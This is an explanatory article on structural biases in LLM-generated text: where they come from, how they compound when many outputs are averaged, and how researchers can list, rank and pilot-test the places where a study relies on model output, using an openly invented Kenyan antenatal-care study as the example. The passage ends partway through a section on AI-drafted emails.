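# Structural biases in LLM-generated text and how to anticipate their effects on research

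## What structural bias in generated text is

Structural bias in generated text is a tendency to err in the same direction across many prompts and users, and it comes from how developers build and train the model. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and developers then train them further to follow instructions. Their output leans towards American English, Western perspectives, stereotyped descriptions of people and much-cited literature. Scholars now use LLMs to polish drafts, summarise papers, write case descriptions and label data, so a bias that would hardly matter in one email can recur in every item of a dataset.

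### How the text comes to lean

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then the software picks one and adds it to the text. Bias can enter through the probabilities or through how the software picks a token.

The probabilities come first from pretraining. Developers gather and filter text from across the internet and run the model through billions or trillions of examples, a process that takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Patterns that are common in that collection become probable in the output, and the collection is lopsided. The makers of the big commercial models do not publish their mix, but the web archive Common Crawl is probably its largest ingredient. San Martín (2025), in *Toward human-centered AI-assisted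 terminology work*, reports that 42.08% of one 2025 release of the archive was in English, with Russian a distant second at 6.48%. In a filtered version, 51.3% of the content sat on servers in the United States and 3.4% on servers in India. (A server's location is only a rough guide to where an author lives.)

Post-training then adjusts the probabilities with example answers and ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. But raters like familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,874 pairs of answers from a public ratings dataset. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same score for correctness, but the more predictable one tended to score higher for helpfulness. The paper measured predictability as the log-probability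 of the answer under a pretrained model that had not been post-trained, and estimated its weight in the ratings, α, at 0.57 with one such model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero.

Suppose several answers are equally good, and pretraining gave one of them probability p. Training on ratings of this kind makes its probability proportional to p^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β and β is the strength of the penalty that holds the model near its pretrained state. Since γ exceeds 1, likely answers become likelier. At γ = 2, three equally good answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would end up at about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The formula describes the optimum of an idealised training objective, which real training only approaches. Raters' own surroundings also influence their ratings, and San Martín notes that post-training often rests on North American norms. Developers usually train a second program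 to imitate the raters, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that this can magnify small quirks in the raters' scores.

The remaining step is picking each token from the model's probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual rules. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Truncation discards the least likely tokens and draws at random from the rest. A low "temperature" makes likely tokens even more likely before the draw. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, measured how much each rule reduces variety. They fed short openings from the training text of OLMo, an open model, back into the model and compared its continuations with the original ones. On a measure that roughly counts distinguishable continuations, the training text scored 339, greedy decoding 219, and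 drawing tokens in exact proportion to the model's own probabilities 297, so the picking rule explains much of the narrowing but not all of it. Two other open models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, showed the same pattern. These continuations were only two to four tokens long, far shorter than a literature review, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports combinations of model and dataset in which the output was more varied than the text it should have matched.

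Each training stage's contribution is easier to see in a model with public checkpoints from different stages of training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), Vo, Dang and colleagues put 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice ("choose a random popular butterfly") to Olmo 3 7B at four points in its training. A single answer took more than 65% of the tries on 17.8% of the requests straight after pretraining, and on 51.5% by the end of post-training. But most of these favourites vanished when they placed the same questions inside everyday scenarios, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The share of requests with a favourite that survived rewording rose only from 9.8% to 12.6% during post-training. So the favourites that survived rewording came mostly from pretraining, which fits an earlier finding on cognitive biases in LLMs in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed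 by Finetuning* (2025). Among newer commercial models, a single answer dominated on 77.7% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and 54.5% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though again most of those favourites depended on the wording.

### What the term covers

*AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on reducing bias while a model generates text, defines bias in an LLM as systematic, non-random deviation from a reference. The word "structural" adds that the deviation comes from how the model was built, so it recurs across unrelated users and differently worded requests. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, use "structural bias" more narrowly, for a linguistic advantage that appears at several stages of a model's development. The wider sense suits researchers better because they usually see only the model's output.

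Unlike structural bias, random error makes answers to the same prompt vary from run to run in no consistent direction, so averaging the answers reduces it.

Invented facts also differ from structural bias, although the two can overlap. A fabricated reference is false whichever view it supports, while a structurally biased literature review may contain only true sentences but cover studies from just three countries. The two overlap when a model invents facts more often about some subjects than others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that recall events and customs of the Global North accurately but omit or make up their counterparts in regions with less documentation online. Each made-up festival is a factual error, and the uneven rate of invention across regions is a structural bias.

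Slant can also come from the user's prompt. Someone who asks why a policy failed will get reasons for failure, and a neutral question removes the problem. Rewording the prompt, as in Vo and colleagues' study, helps distinguish this kind of slant from a bias in the model. One version of Olmo 3 answered 42 to 73% of direct requests for a random number, but to only 13% of requests set in a scenario. When the request was for a butterfly, it named the monarch 100% of the time when asked directly and 93% of the time in a scenario, so only the preference for the monarch looks like a property of the model.

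Popularity bias, the tendency to over-cite literature that is already much cited, affects references. In the text itself, the following kinds of structural bias matter most for scholarship.

- **Anglophone bias** favours English, and American English in particular. A historian in Lagos who writes "labour" and "programme" may get "labor" and "program" back from an edit, since American English is what Nayeem and Rafiei found models mostly produce when the prompt names no variety. Other languages feel the effect as well. San Martín cites an experiment in which 16% of the linguistic errors in French and Dutch text from GPT-4 and two smaller models showed clear English influence.
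- **Western-centred bias** lets the institutions, knowledge and viewpoints of Western countries stand in for the world's. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) collected university recommendations from small open models. Those from Llama-3.1-8B, the broadest of them, reached 48% of the world's countries, and those from Google's Gemma reached 17.4%, with the fullest lists for a small group of Western nations.
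- **Stereotypical bias** attaches stock traits to a group. In *Insidious by Design* (2026), a story that opened with "Nompilo Tshuma" getting out of bed became one about a character in a poor area, striving and sustained by a family's sacrifice. The same opening with the name "Schalk" produced a character with a plan. A lecturer who asks for two teaching cases could get that contrast without having asked for it.

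### Biased relative to what?

Each of those examples depends on a standard of comparison, which authors often leave unstated. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the silent "relative to". It cites Ghosh and Wilson's (2025) review of 189 papers on bias in AI, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, which found no working definition of "bias" in 82% of them.

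Omitting the baseline matters because a different baseline can reverse the result. Suppose a model writes 100 short case descriptions of nurses, and 60 of the nurses are women, while women make up 88% of the country's nurses and 95% of the nurses in cases written by people. The model's share of women is 28 points too low compared with the workforce, 35 points too low compared with human writing, and 10 points too high compared with an even split, which someone might defend as the fair standard. A test that reports "gender bias" without naming its baseline could be reporting any of these differences.

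Published tests compare generated text with different baselines. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the traits in generated texts with real population statistics. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), a study of job recommendations, measures distance from perfect equality, though it acknowledges that not every idea of fairness requires a uniform distribution. Wu and Farnia used existing text as their baseline.

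*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) shows how to state the baseline properly. It uses 722 records of the United Nations Security Council to test GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3-70B, Mistral-22B-Small and Qwen3-30B. In one test, the model had to vote as a permanent member on each of 66 drafts that the council had not adopted, and the score was the gap between that vote and the country's real one. In another, the model read a resolution that had passed, was falsely told that it had been vetoed, and had to name the country most likely to have vetoed it. Over five tests, the outputs placed the United States, Britain and France closer to support than the baselines warranted, and Russia and China closer to opposition.

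The voting test is more convincing than the veto test because it compares an answer with a recorded fact. The veto test counts any concentration on one country as bias, because no permanent member had voted against those resolutions. But a diplomat who knew the council's history might well name Russia most often too. An explicit baseline at least lets readers debate whether such a concentration is bias.

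Murray-Rust and colleagues would go further and drop the word "bias". They argue that when a model writes an essay, there is no decision to audit and no agreed correct output, so it is better to ask what position the text is written from. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise holds that every allegation of bias rests on some conception of justice. This argument is persuasive for open-ended writing, but most research tasks come with a standard, such as a journal's house style, the population a study claims to cover, or a voting record. Where there is no standard, a researcher can still describe the lean ("eight of the ten examples are from the United States") and let readers judge it.

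### Why the direction of an error matters

Suppose a researcher averages n model outputs to estimate some share between 0 and 1. Each output misses the truth by a fixed amount b, the same every time, plus a random amount that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. If the random parts are independent of one another, their average has variance σ²/n. The fixed part is untouched, because the average of n copies of b is b. Hence

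mean squared error = b² + σ²/n.

Take b = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, so that the random part of any single output is typically four times the size of the fixed part. The typical error, meaning the square root of the mean squared error, then behaves like this:

| Outputs averaged | Random part | Fixed part | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.206 |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
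| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

With one text, the bias is almost invisible. With 16 texts, the two parts of the error are equal. Adding more reduces the error only slightly and never brings it below 0.05.

The usual statistics don't reveal this bias. At n = 100, a standard 95% confidence interval extends about 0.04 either side of an estimate that is, on average, 0.05 off. If the random error is normally distributed, that interval contains the true value about 29% of the time. A larger sample narrows the interval and lowers that percentage further.

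Asking several models instead of one is a limited remedy because their errors tend to coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasters with equally large errors cuts the spread of those errors by about 8% when the correlation is 0.77, compared with about 32% when it is 0.2. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%. Better models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found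 more agreement in error among the more accurate models.

Because the bias has a steady direction, a researcher who has measured b against a set of checked answers can subtract it. A researcher who knows only the sign of b can still say whether a finding is probably too high or too low.

### Where it enters a study

The most familiar way bias enters a text is through wording, as when a model edits a paragraph and changes its dialect or the strength of a claim. Bias can also enter through content the model supplies, such as an explanation, a research question, the outline of an argument, a patient history, an interview scenario or the invented people in survey questions.

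Generated references are also biased. The *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search (GAI&AS)* (2026) describes a test by Mashhadi and Kalhor in which three models reconstructed the coauthor lists of highly cited researchers at about twice the rate of less cited ones. Summaries can change the values a source expresses. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, documents cases in which an early GPT-3 altered or inverted the values in the texts it received.

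The last route is data, where researchers use the model's output itself as evidence, either as labels on documents or as answers from simulated respondents. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled Bengali social media posts, and all defaulted to the same cautious categories, with "neutral" making up 65.3% of the sentiment labels. Here n can be many thousands, which makes the random error nearly disappear and leaves b as almost all of the total error.

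## Listing where a study depends on generated text

To anticipate bias, the researcher first writes a dependency list, a table of every place where the study will rely on model output. For each task, the researcher records what the model will supply, which bias is likely, in which direction it would shift the result, which claim it would affect, and whether anyone could notice it.

The team should write the list before anyone runs a prompt. Someone who has already read forty generated patient histories and found them plausible will struggle to say what a fair set would have looked like. If the team writes down the direction of bias it expects beforehand, that prediction can be tested. At the planning stage, the team can also still give a task to a person instead of a model.

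### Why the authors have to write it

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) examined 1,194,287 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They used 379 "marker" words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became much more common in abstracts in 2024. For each word, they fitted a straight line to its frequency in 2018–2022 and extended the line to 2025 to estimate p, the share of papers that would contain the word if nobody used an LLM.

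Let q be the share of papers that really contain the word, β the share written with some LLM help, and r the share of those assisted papers that contain the word. Then q = (1 − β)p + βr, and so β = (q − p)/(r − p). Nobody can observe r, but it cannot exceed 1, which gives a lower bound:

β ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p).

In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, had LLM help. One word gives a weak bound because many assisted abstracts lack it. Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a larger set brings the observed share closer to 100% and tightens the bound, but too large a set also brings the expected share close to 100% and makes the estimate unstable. Holzwarth and colleagues took the highest bound among the sets with an acceptable standard error. On simulated data, this method came within two percentage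 points of the true share.

They estimate that 89% of papers showed signs of LLM use in December 2025, and 77% over the whole year. To compare sections of different lengths, they also took a random 255-word passage, about the length of an abstract, from each. The December estimate was 68% for passages from the Discussion and 32% for passages from the Methods. For whole Methods sections it was 54%, since a longer text has more places for an edit.

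The straight-line assumption is the weak point, because three years after ChatGPT's release, some authors may have picked up its vocabulary and others may have learned to avoid it. Other word counts confirm that the change is broad. "Underscores" appeared in 0.8% of full texts in journals from the publisher MDPI in 2021 and 22.8% in 2025, according to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026). *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that words favoured by AI rose by 128% in the abstracts of arXiv preprints and 131% in the body text between 2015 and 2025.

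But these counts don't distinguish a grammar fix from a drafted argument. They record only whether a text contains a marker word such as "potential", which a model can add while correcting one sentence or while writing the whole Discussion. Surveys do separate the two uses. In one that Holzwarth and colleagues list, covering 816 researchers between November 2023 and April 2024, 50% had used an LLM to fix grammar or rephrase and 21% to draft paragraphs from ideas. An editor who assumes that a new submission involved an LLM will usually be right, but only the authors can say which of its claims depend on one.

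### An example from western Kenya

In this invented example, a team is studying antenatal care in western Kenya. To learn why women missed clinic visits, it records short interviews with 1,000 rural women, who speak Dholuo, and 1,000 women in towns, who speak Swahili. It also asks nurses to read vignettes (short fictional case histories of patients) and say what advice they would give. The team plans to use an LLM for the literature review, English editing, the vignettes and the coding of the interviews (sorting each answer into categories such as cost, distance or disrespectful staff).

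| Task | What the model supplies | Likely bias | Expected direction | Claim that could move | Who could notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | A list of papers with summaries | Popularity and Western-centred bias | Too few papers from Kenyan journals, so the gap in research looks too large | "No earlier study has examined how rural clinics here treat women" | A local specialist |
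| English editing: spelling | Reworded sentences | American English default | "Labour ward" becomes "labor ward" | None | Any reader |
| English editing: strength of claims | Reworded sentences | Firmer or weaker wording | Unknown | "Distance is associated with missed visits" | The authors, if they compare versions |
| Vignettes | Names, jobs, schooling and family details | Stereotypical bias | Rural women have less schooling than real patients, so the difference in advice looks too large | "Nurses give rural women simpler advice" | A midwife, or a reader if the team publishes the vignettes |
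| Coding of interviews | A category for each answer | Differential error: more mistakes in Dholuo than in Swahili | The model misses more complaints from rural women, so their share looks too low | "Disrespect is mainly a problem in town clinics" | Nobody, unless Dholuo speakers label some answers too |

Editing has two rows because it carries two risks with very different consequences. An entry can be "unknown", which marks something to find out in a pilot test.

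The last row could do the most damage. Suppose 40% of both town and rural women complain of disrespectful staff, and the model detects 90% of these complaints in Swahili but 70% in Dholuo. If it makes no other mistakes, the team will report 36% for town women and 28% for rural women. The whole eight-point difference comes from the model, but to a reader it would look like a plausible finding about town clinics.

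### From ranking to checking hours

The team cannot check everything equally, so it scores each entry from 1 to 3 for likely size, consequence and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores. Engineers rank possible faults in much the same way, in a procedure called failure mode and effects analysis. If the team has four working days for checking, or 32 hours, a split in proportion to the products looks like this:

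| Entry | Size | Consequence | Difficulty of detection | Product | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding of interviews | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 13.5 |
| Vignettes | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| Literature review | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Editing: strength of claims | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Editing: spelling | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

Published tests can inform the size scores. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) had 12 models from OpenAI and Mistral each invent 10,000 people, then measured how strongly identity traits were associated with social ones. They used a normalised form of Cramér's V, where 0 means no association and anything above 1 counts as very high. Names and occupations scored between 0.94 and 1.44 in every model, while gender and education scored between 0.34 and 0.56. The Kenyan team should therefore check closely which jobs are paired with which names.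 However, the scores measure departure from complete independence, and names and jobs are not independent in real populations either.

The products are only a rough guide, because 27 is not measurably nine times as bad as 3. Some checks also take less than their share of the time. Setting the house style to British English and running a spellchecker takes minutes, which frees more than an hour for the coding. If the team needs only eight vignettes, a midwife could probably write them in less than the nine hours set aside for checking, and it would then be sensible to leave the model out of that task.

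### What published guidance asks for

The European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) call for some of this foresight. They say researchers should know that training data can skew a model's answers, that models tend to agree with the user, and that citations and summaries can be wrong. They also say researchers should report which tools they used "substantially" and discuss possible biases and any steps taken against them. The guidelines come closest to requiring a plan when they recommend that funders ask applicants what role generative AI will have in the proposed research.

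They do not call for a list by task, an expected direction, the claim at risk or a pilot test. They also treat basic editorial support as not substantial, while a literature review or data interpretation could be. That exemption is reasonable for correcting the Kenyan team's spelling, but it could also cover an edit that changes "is associated with" to "causes".

Guidance for evidence synthesis (systematic reviews and similar work that combines many studies) is more demanding. The *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025), from Cochrane and three other organisations that produce such reviews, builds on the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations. It requires review authors to justify using a tool and show that it suits their review. Flemyng explains in *Right tool, right job* that RAISE currently classes every LLM-based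 tool as "proceed with mitigations", so review authors must either check its output or validate it within the review. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, specifies human checking for tasks such as drafting text and translating search queries, and validation for screening, data extraction and quality assessment. Its checklist includes known language and geographic biases and whether performance can change over time.

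RAISE also expects authors to set any pass mark in advance, although Flemyng says that the field has not agreed on what is good enough. One example is CESAR, a Cochrane project that will try AI tools on about 15 review updates. It will drop a screening tool that finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies, or one whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely below 95%.

A pass mark of this kind limits the number of errors a tool can make, but not their direction. Imagine a review with 200 relevant studies, ten of them Kenyan, and a tool that finds every study except those ten. The tool passes because it found 95% of the studies, but the review contains no evidence from Kenya. The checklist question about geography might lead someone to check for this, but neither the checklist nor Cochrane's reporting template has an item where authors predict the direction of the errors or name the finding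 that would change. RAISE also covers only evidence synthesis, so in the Kenyan study it would apply at most to the literature review.

### Why published error rates do not transfer

Published error rates may not apply to the model a team is using, because rates change from model to model, and not always for the better. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the average association score fell from 0.803 in GPT-3.5 to 0.678 in GPT-4o, then rose to 0.838 in GPT-4.1 and 0.950 in GPT-5. A team that moved to GPT-5 but relied on the GPT-4o figure would have expected a much weaker association than it got.

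Where a bias appears carries over from one model to another better than its size does, since names and occupations were strongly associated in all 12 models. But even the direction of a bias can reverse. OpenAI's models before GPT-5 gave information technology jobs to 3.7% of lesbian characters and 9.5% of gay male characters on average, while GPT-5 gave them to 22% and 16%, respectively.

Models are often old by the time a test of them is published. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed 11,628 records on LLMs in medicine. On average, the newest model a record named was about four months old at publication in early 2023 and about eighteen months old in mid-2026. Of the records that named a model, 67.8% gave enough detail to identify the version, but only half of the randomised trials did. Bin Tareaf and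 colleagues traced only 43 records to sub-Saharan Africa, so the Kenyan team is unlikely to find a test from a setting like its own.

Abstracts often make a test seem broader than it was. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) estimate that 52.5% of abstracts in their sample of LLM evaluations drew conclusions about "AI" in general, while only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the test. They add that testing a weaker model does not make a result wrong. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) likewise distinguishes a historical measurement, which can remain sound for years, from a claim about what models do now.

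An error rate measured on one dataset may not hold on another, even for the same model. Suppose a model mislabels 3% of English answers and 20% of Swahili ones. Its overall error rate is 4.7% on a test set that is 90% English and 10% Swahili, but 14.9% on a dataset that is 30% English and 70% Swahili.

The prompt also affects the results. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) describes a protocol-identification task in which accuracy was 0% when the background material came before the instruction and 100% when the instruction came first. Adding a step in which the model reviewed its own answer raised accuracy from 0% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 but only from 10% to 30% for ChatGPT-5.4. Each figure is based on ten tries, which is too few to estimate a precise rate but enough to show a change from 0% to 100%.

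### Designing a pilot test

A pilot test replaces the guesses in the dependency list with measurements from the model, prompt and language that the study will use. Before the test, the team settles on the model version, the full prompt, the settings and any tools such as web search, and records them with the date. The team also decides which results would change the plan. For the interviews, it might decide that people will code all the Dholuo answers if the model catches fewer than 80% of the complaints in that language.

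Next, the team draws answers at random from each language, and people label them without seeing the model's labels. The sample needs enough answers with complaints to measure how many the model catches. If 40% of answers contain one, about 125 answers in each language will include 50 with complaints. The team can use the other 75 to measure how often the model reports a complaint that nobody made. At two minutes an answer, labeling all 250 takes a little over eight hours, well within the 13.5 hours for this entry.

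Suppose the model catches 45 of the 50 complaints in Swahili and 35 of the 50 in Dholuo. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way. The pilot therefore supports the predicted direction but gives only a rough estimate of the size, so correcting the final figures would take a larger validation sample. Even a model that misses none of 50 complaints could have a true miss rate of about 6%.

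Here the Dholuo result is 70%, below the limit, so people must code the remaining 875 answers. That takes about 29 hours, which the team needs to know before setting the schedule. If the team would rather revise the prompt, it should test the new version on fresh answers, because a prompt adjusted to one set of answers will score better on that set than on others.

The other tasks need different pilots:

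- For the literature review, a local specialist lists 20 relevant Kenyan papers in advance, and the team counts how many the model finds.
- For editing, the team runs 20 paragraphs from its own earlier papers through the model and marks every change in the strength of a claim. This can fill in the "unknown" in the list.
- For the vignettes, a swap test (the same prompt with one detail changed) can compare rural and town patients, with the clinic's register as the baseline for schooling and jobs.

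The team should save every output, because it may not be able to reproduce them. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) tracks papers published after the developer had withdrawn the model they used. If the developer retires or updates the model halfway through the Kenyan study, the team has to repeat the pilot on the replacement before coding any more interviews. It can then compare the new labels with the saved ones to see whether the two models make the same mistakes.

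## How drafting and editing change dialect, style and meaning

An LLM that edits a paragraph can change its spelling, style and claims. In its dependency list, the Kenyan team rated the spelling change as harmless and marked the direction of any change in the claims as "unknown". Published tests can narrow the possibilities, and they suggest that the wording of the request matters a great deal.

### Where the American default comes from

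Nayeem and Rafiei used 1,813 matched word pairs to track American English through each stage of a model's development. Most are spelling pairs, such as color/colour, and the rest are different words for the same thing, such as elevator/lift. For each pair, they calculated the American form's share of all uses of either form. In six collections of pretraining text, the average American share for spelling ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. For vocabulary, it ranged from 61% to 75%. In 21 public post-training datasets, 76% of the 28.9 million matching words were American, and American forms were more common in every dataset.

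Some of these counts are debatable. The list treats "organize" and "program" as American, though plenty of British publishers print "organize" and British programmers write "program". Other pairs can overcount British usage. Nayeem and Rafiei dropped mail/post from one dataset because "post" there usually meant something on a website. Such cases make the percentages less accurate, but they probably can't account for a lean that appears in all 27 collections.

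The next stage is tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokeniser uses an average of 2.65 tokens for the American spellings on the list and 2.77 for the British ones, and 2.21 for American vocabulary and 2.57 for British. Eight of nine tokenisers use fewer tokens for American forms in both categories, and the ninth, from the Italian model Velvet, is about even on spelling. The tokeniser of StableLM 2, which has a British developer, splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does. Developers who reuse a component can evidently inherit its bias too.

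A word that takes fewer tokens is not necessarily one the model finds more probable, so Nayeem and Rafiei tested probability separately. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional word and calculated the average loss per token,

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens),

where T is the number of tokens in the sentence. A higher loss means a less expected sentence. Even among pairs with equal numbers of tokens, the British sentence had the higher loss in all ten model versions they tried. Those versions came from five model families, and in each family the gap was wider after post-training than before it.

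In the last stage, output, ten models answered questions in about 50 words, once when asked for English and once when asked for British English. The questions came from Natural Questions, which contains factual queries, and ELI5, which contains informal requests for explanations. None of the questions contained a word from the list. The table gives the percentage of answers that Nayeem and Rafiei's scoring method, DIALIGN, classed as American.

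| Model | Natural Questions, "English" | Natural Questions, "British English" | ELI5, "English" | ELI5, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 | 45 | 77 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76 | 42 | 73 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76 | 51 | 75 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 42 | 73 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 47 | 69 | 30 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74 | 70 | 73 | 67 |

Asking for British English helped a lot with the larger models and hardly at all with the smallest. Newer models have replaced all six, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. GPT-4o's "British" answers were American 45% of the time, but what that figure means depends on how DIALIGN works.

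### How DIALIGN scores a text

DIALIGN compares a text's phrases with their frequencies in American and British books.

1. It cuts the text into every run of two to five consecutive words. A text of N words has 4N − 10 of them, so a 50-word answer has 190.
2. It discards runs that contain the name of a person, place or organisation, and runs made up entirely of common words such as "of the".
3. It looks up how often each remaining run, g, appears in the American and British collections of Google Books, averaged over 1950 to 2022. Call these frequencies A and B. If either is zero, it discards the run.
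4. It computes the direction and strength of the evidence, LR(g) = log₂(A/B), which is positive for American runs and negative for British ones.
5. It weights the run by δ(g) = |A − B|/(A + B), so that phrases about equally common in both collections count for little. If the run contains a word from the list of pairs, it multiplies the weight by 1.5.
6. It adds up the weighted American evidence and the weighted British evidence separately. The American share of the total is the score, and a text that scores above 0.5 counts as American.

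The invented sentence "We were traveling by train at the weekend" shows how the score works, assuming that only two of its phrases pass the filters. "Traveling by train" appears 8 times per hundred million words in American books and 2 times in British ones, so its LR is log₂ 4 = 2 and its δ is 6/10 = 0.6. Because "traveling" is on the list, the phrase's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and it adds 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 to the American side. "At the weekend" has the opposite frequencies, 2 and 8, so its LR is −2. None of its words are on the list, so its weight stays at 0.6 and it adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the British side. The score is 1.8/(1.8 + 1.2) = 0.6, so the sentence counts as American, though the two sides would have tied without the multiplier.

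So an "American" answer may contain no American spelling, only a slight excess of phrases that are more common in American books. DIALIGN picked the right source for 93% of 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost's US coverage and half from the BBC's coverage of England. But the two halves also differ in subject, which may have made them easier to tell apart. A British writer explaining baseball or the US Senate would use many phrases that are more common in American books, and DIALIGN removes only the names. If many of the test questions concerned American subjects, the 45% overstates how far GPT-4o ignored the request. The fall from 79% is safer evidence than either percentage alone, because the questions were the same both times.

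### Varieties with no setting of their own

DIALIGN's American and British shares always add up to 1, so it has to treat an Indian or Nigerian text as leaning American or British. A memo in Indian English might ask to "prepone" a meeting, meaning to bring it forward, but DIALIGN will ignore the phrase if it is missing from one of the book collections. Nayeem and Rafiei have proposed, but not yet built, reference collections from sources such as Indian or Nigerian news sites and institutions, which would let the same formulas compare other varieties.

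Kenyan, Indian and Nigerian English mostly follow British spelling, so asking a model for British English will help to keep "labour ward". It will not stop the model from replacing "boda boda", the Kenyan word for a motorcycle taxi, or polite formulas that a British editor would find old-fashioned.

Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, measured how often regional expressions disappear when language models rewrite text. They collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news texts in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English and searched them for 108 regional expressions. Five small open models then rewrote every text. When prompted to make the text more professional and grammatical, the models removed 53% of the regional expressions. Politeness markers were lost most often (71.5%), as when "Respected sir" became "Hello". Regional grammar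 such as "discuss about" disappeared 56% of the time and regional vocabulary 37%.

The paper's abstract gives a much lower figure, an average loss of about 10% per text. Both figures can be right because the collection contains only 624 regional expressions, so most texts had none to lose and appear to count as zeros in the average. The 53% figure is more relevant to an author who uses such expressions. Some of that loss also came from following the prompt, since many editors would call "discuss about" an error.

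The average loss fell by 29% when the prompt asked the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions", but most of the loss remained. Qwen3-8B kept the most expressions but also strayed furthest from the original texts on the paper's measure of meaning, so keeping these expressions does not guarantee a good edit. Navneet and colleagues did not test commercial models or ask speakers of these varieties to judge the results.

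### When the model supplies the words first

In the cases so far, the model has changed a text that the author wrote. With autocomplete and drafting tools, the model writes first and the author decides what to keep.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, ran an experiment with 60 Indian and 58 American crowdworkers. Each wrote three short pieces in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and a fourth asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen participants received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The instructions to GPT-4o did not mention any culture, but its most common suggestions for food and festivals included pizza, sushi and Christmas.

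Indian participants accepted an average of 25% of the suggestions in each task, and Americans accepted 19%. The model wrote about 53% of the text in the Indian participants' finished pieces and 42% in the Americans'. Indian participants edited at least one suggestion in slightly more of their tasks (63.5% versus 59.4%), and each suggestion they accepted saved them less time. With suggestions, their writing became more like the American participants', and some described their own food and festivals as an outsider might.

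Agarwal and colleagues could separate the effect of the suggestions from existing differences between Indian and American writers because both countries had a group that wrote without help. Their tasks invited cultural detail, whereas a paragraph about sampling methods contains much less that could be lost. The closest equivalent in research is probably an introduction or a fieldwork description, where the author chooses which facts about a place need explaining.

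Starting from a whole draft affects the final text more. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three difficult emails to a supervisor in their own language. Participants wrote one email unaided, one from a direct AI draft and one from an indirect, apologetic AI draft, and could edit both drafts. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the drafts. The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words.

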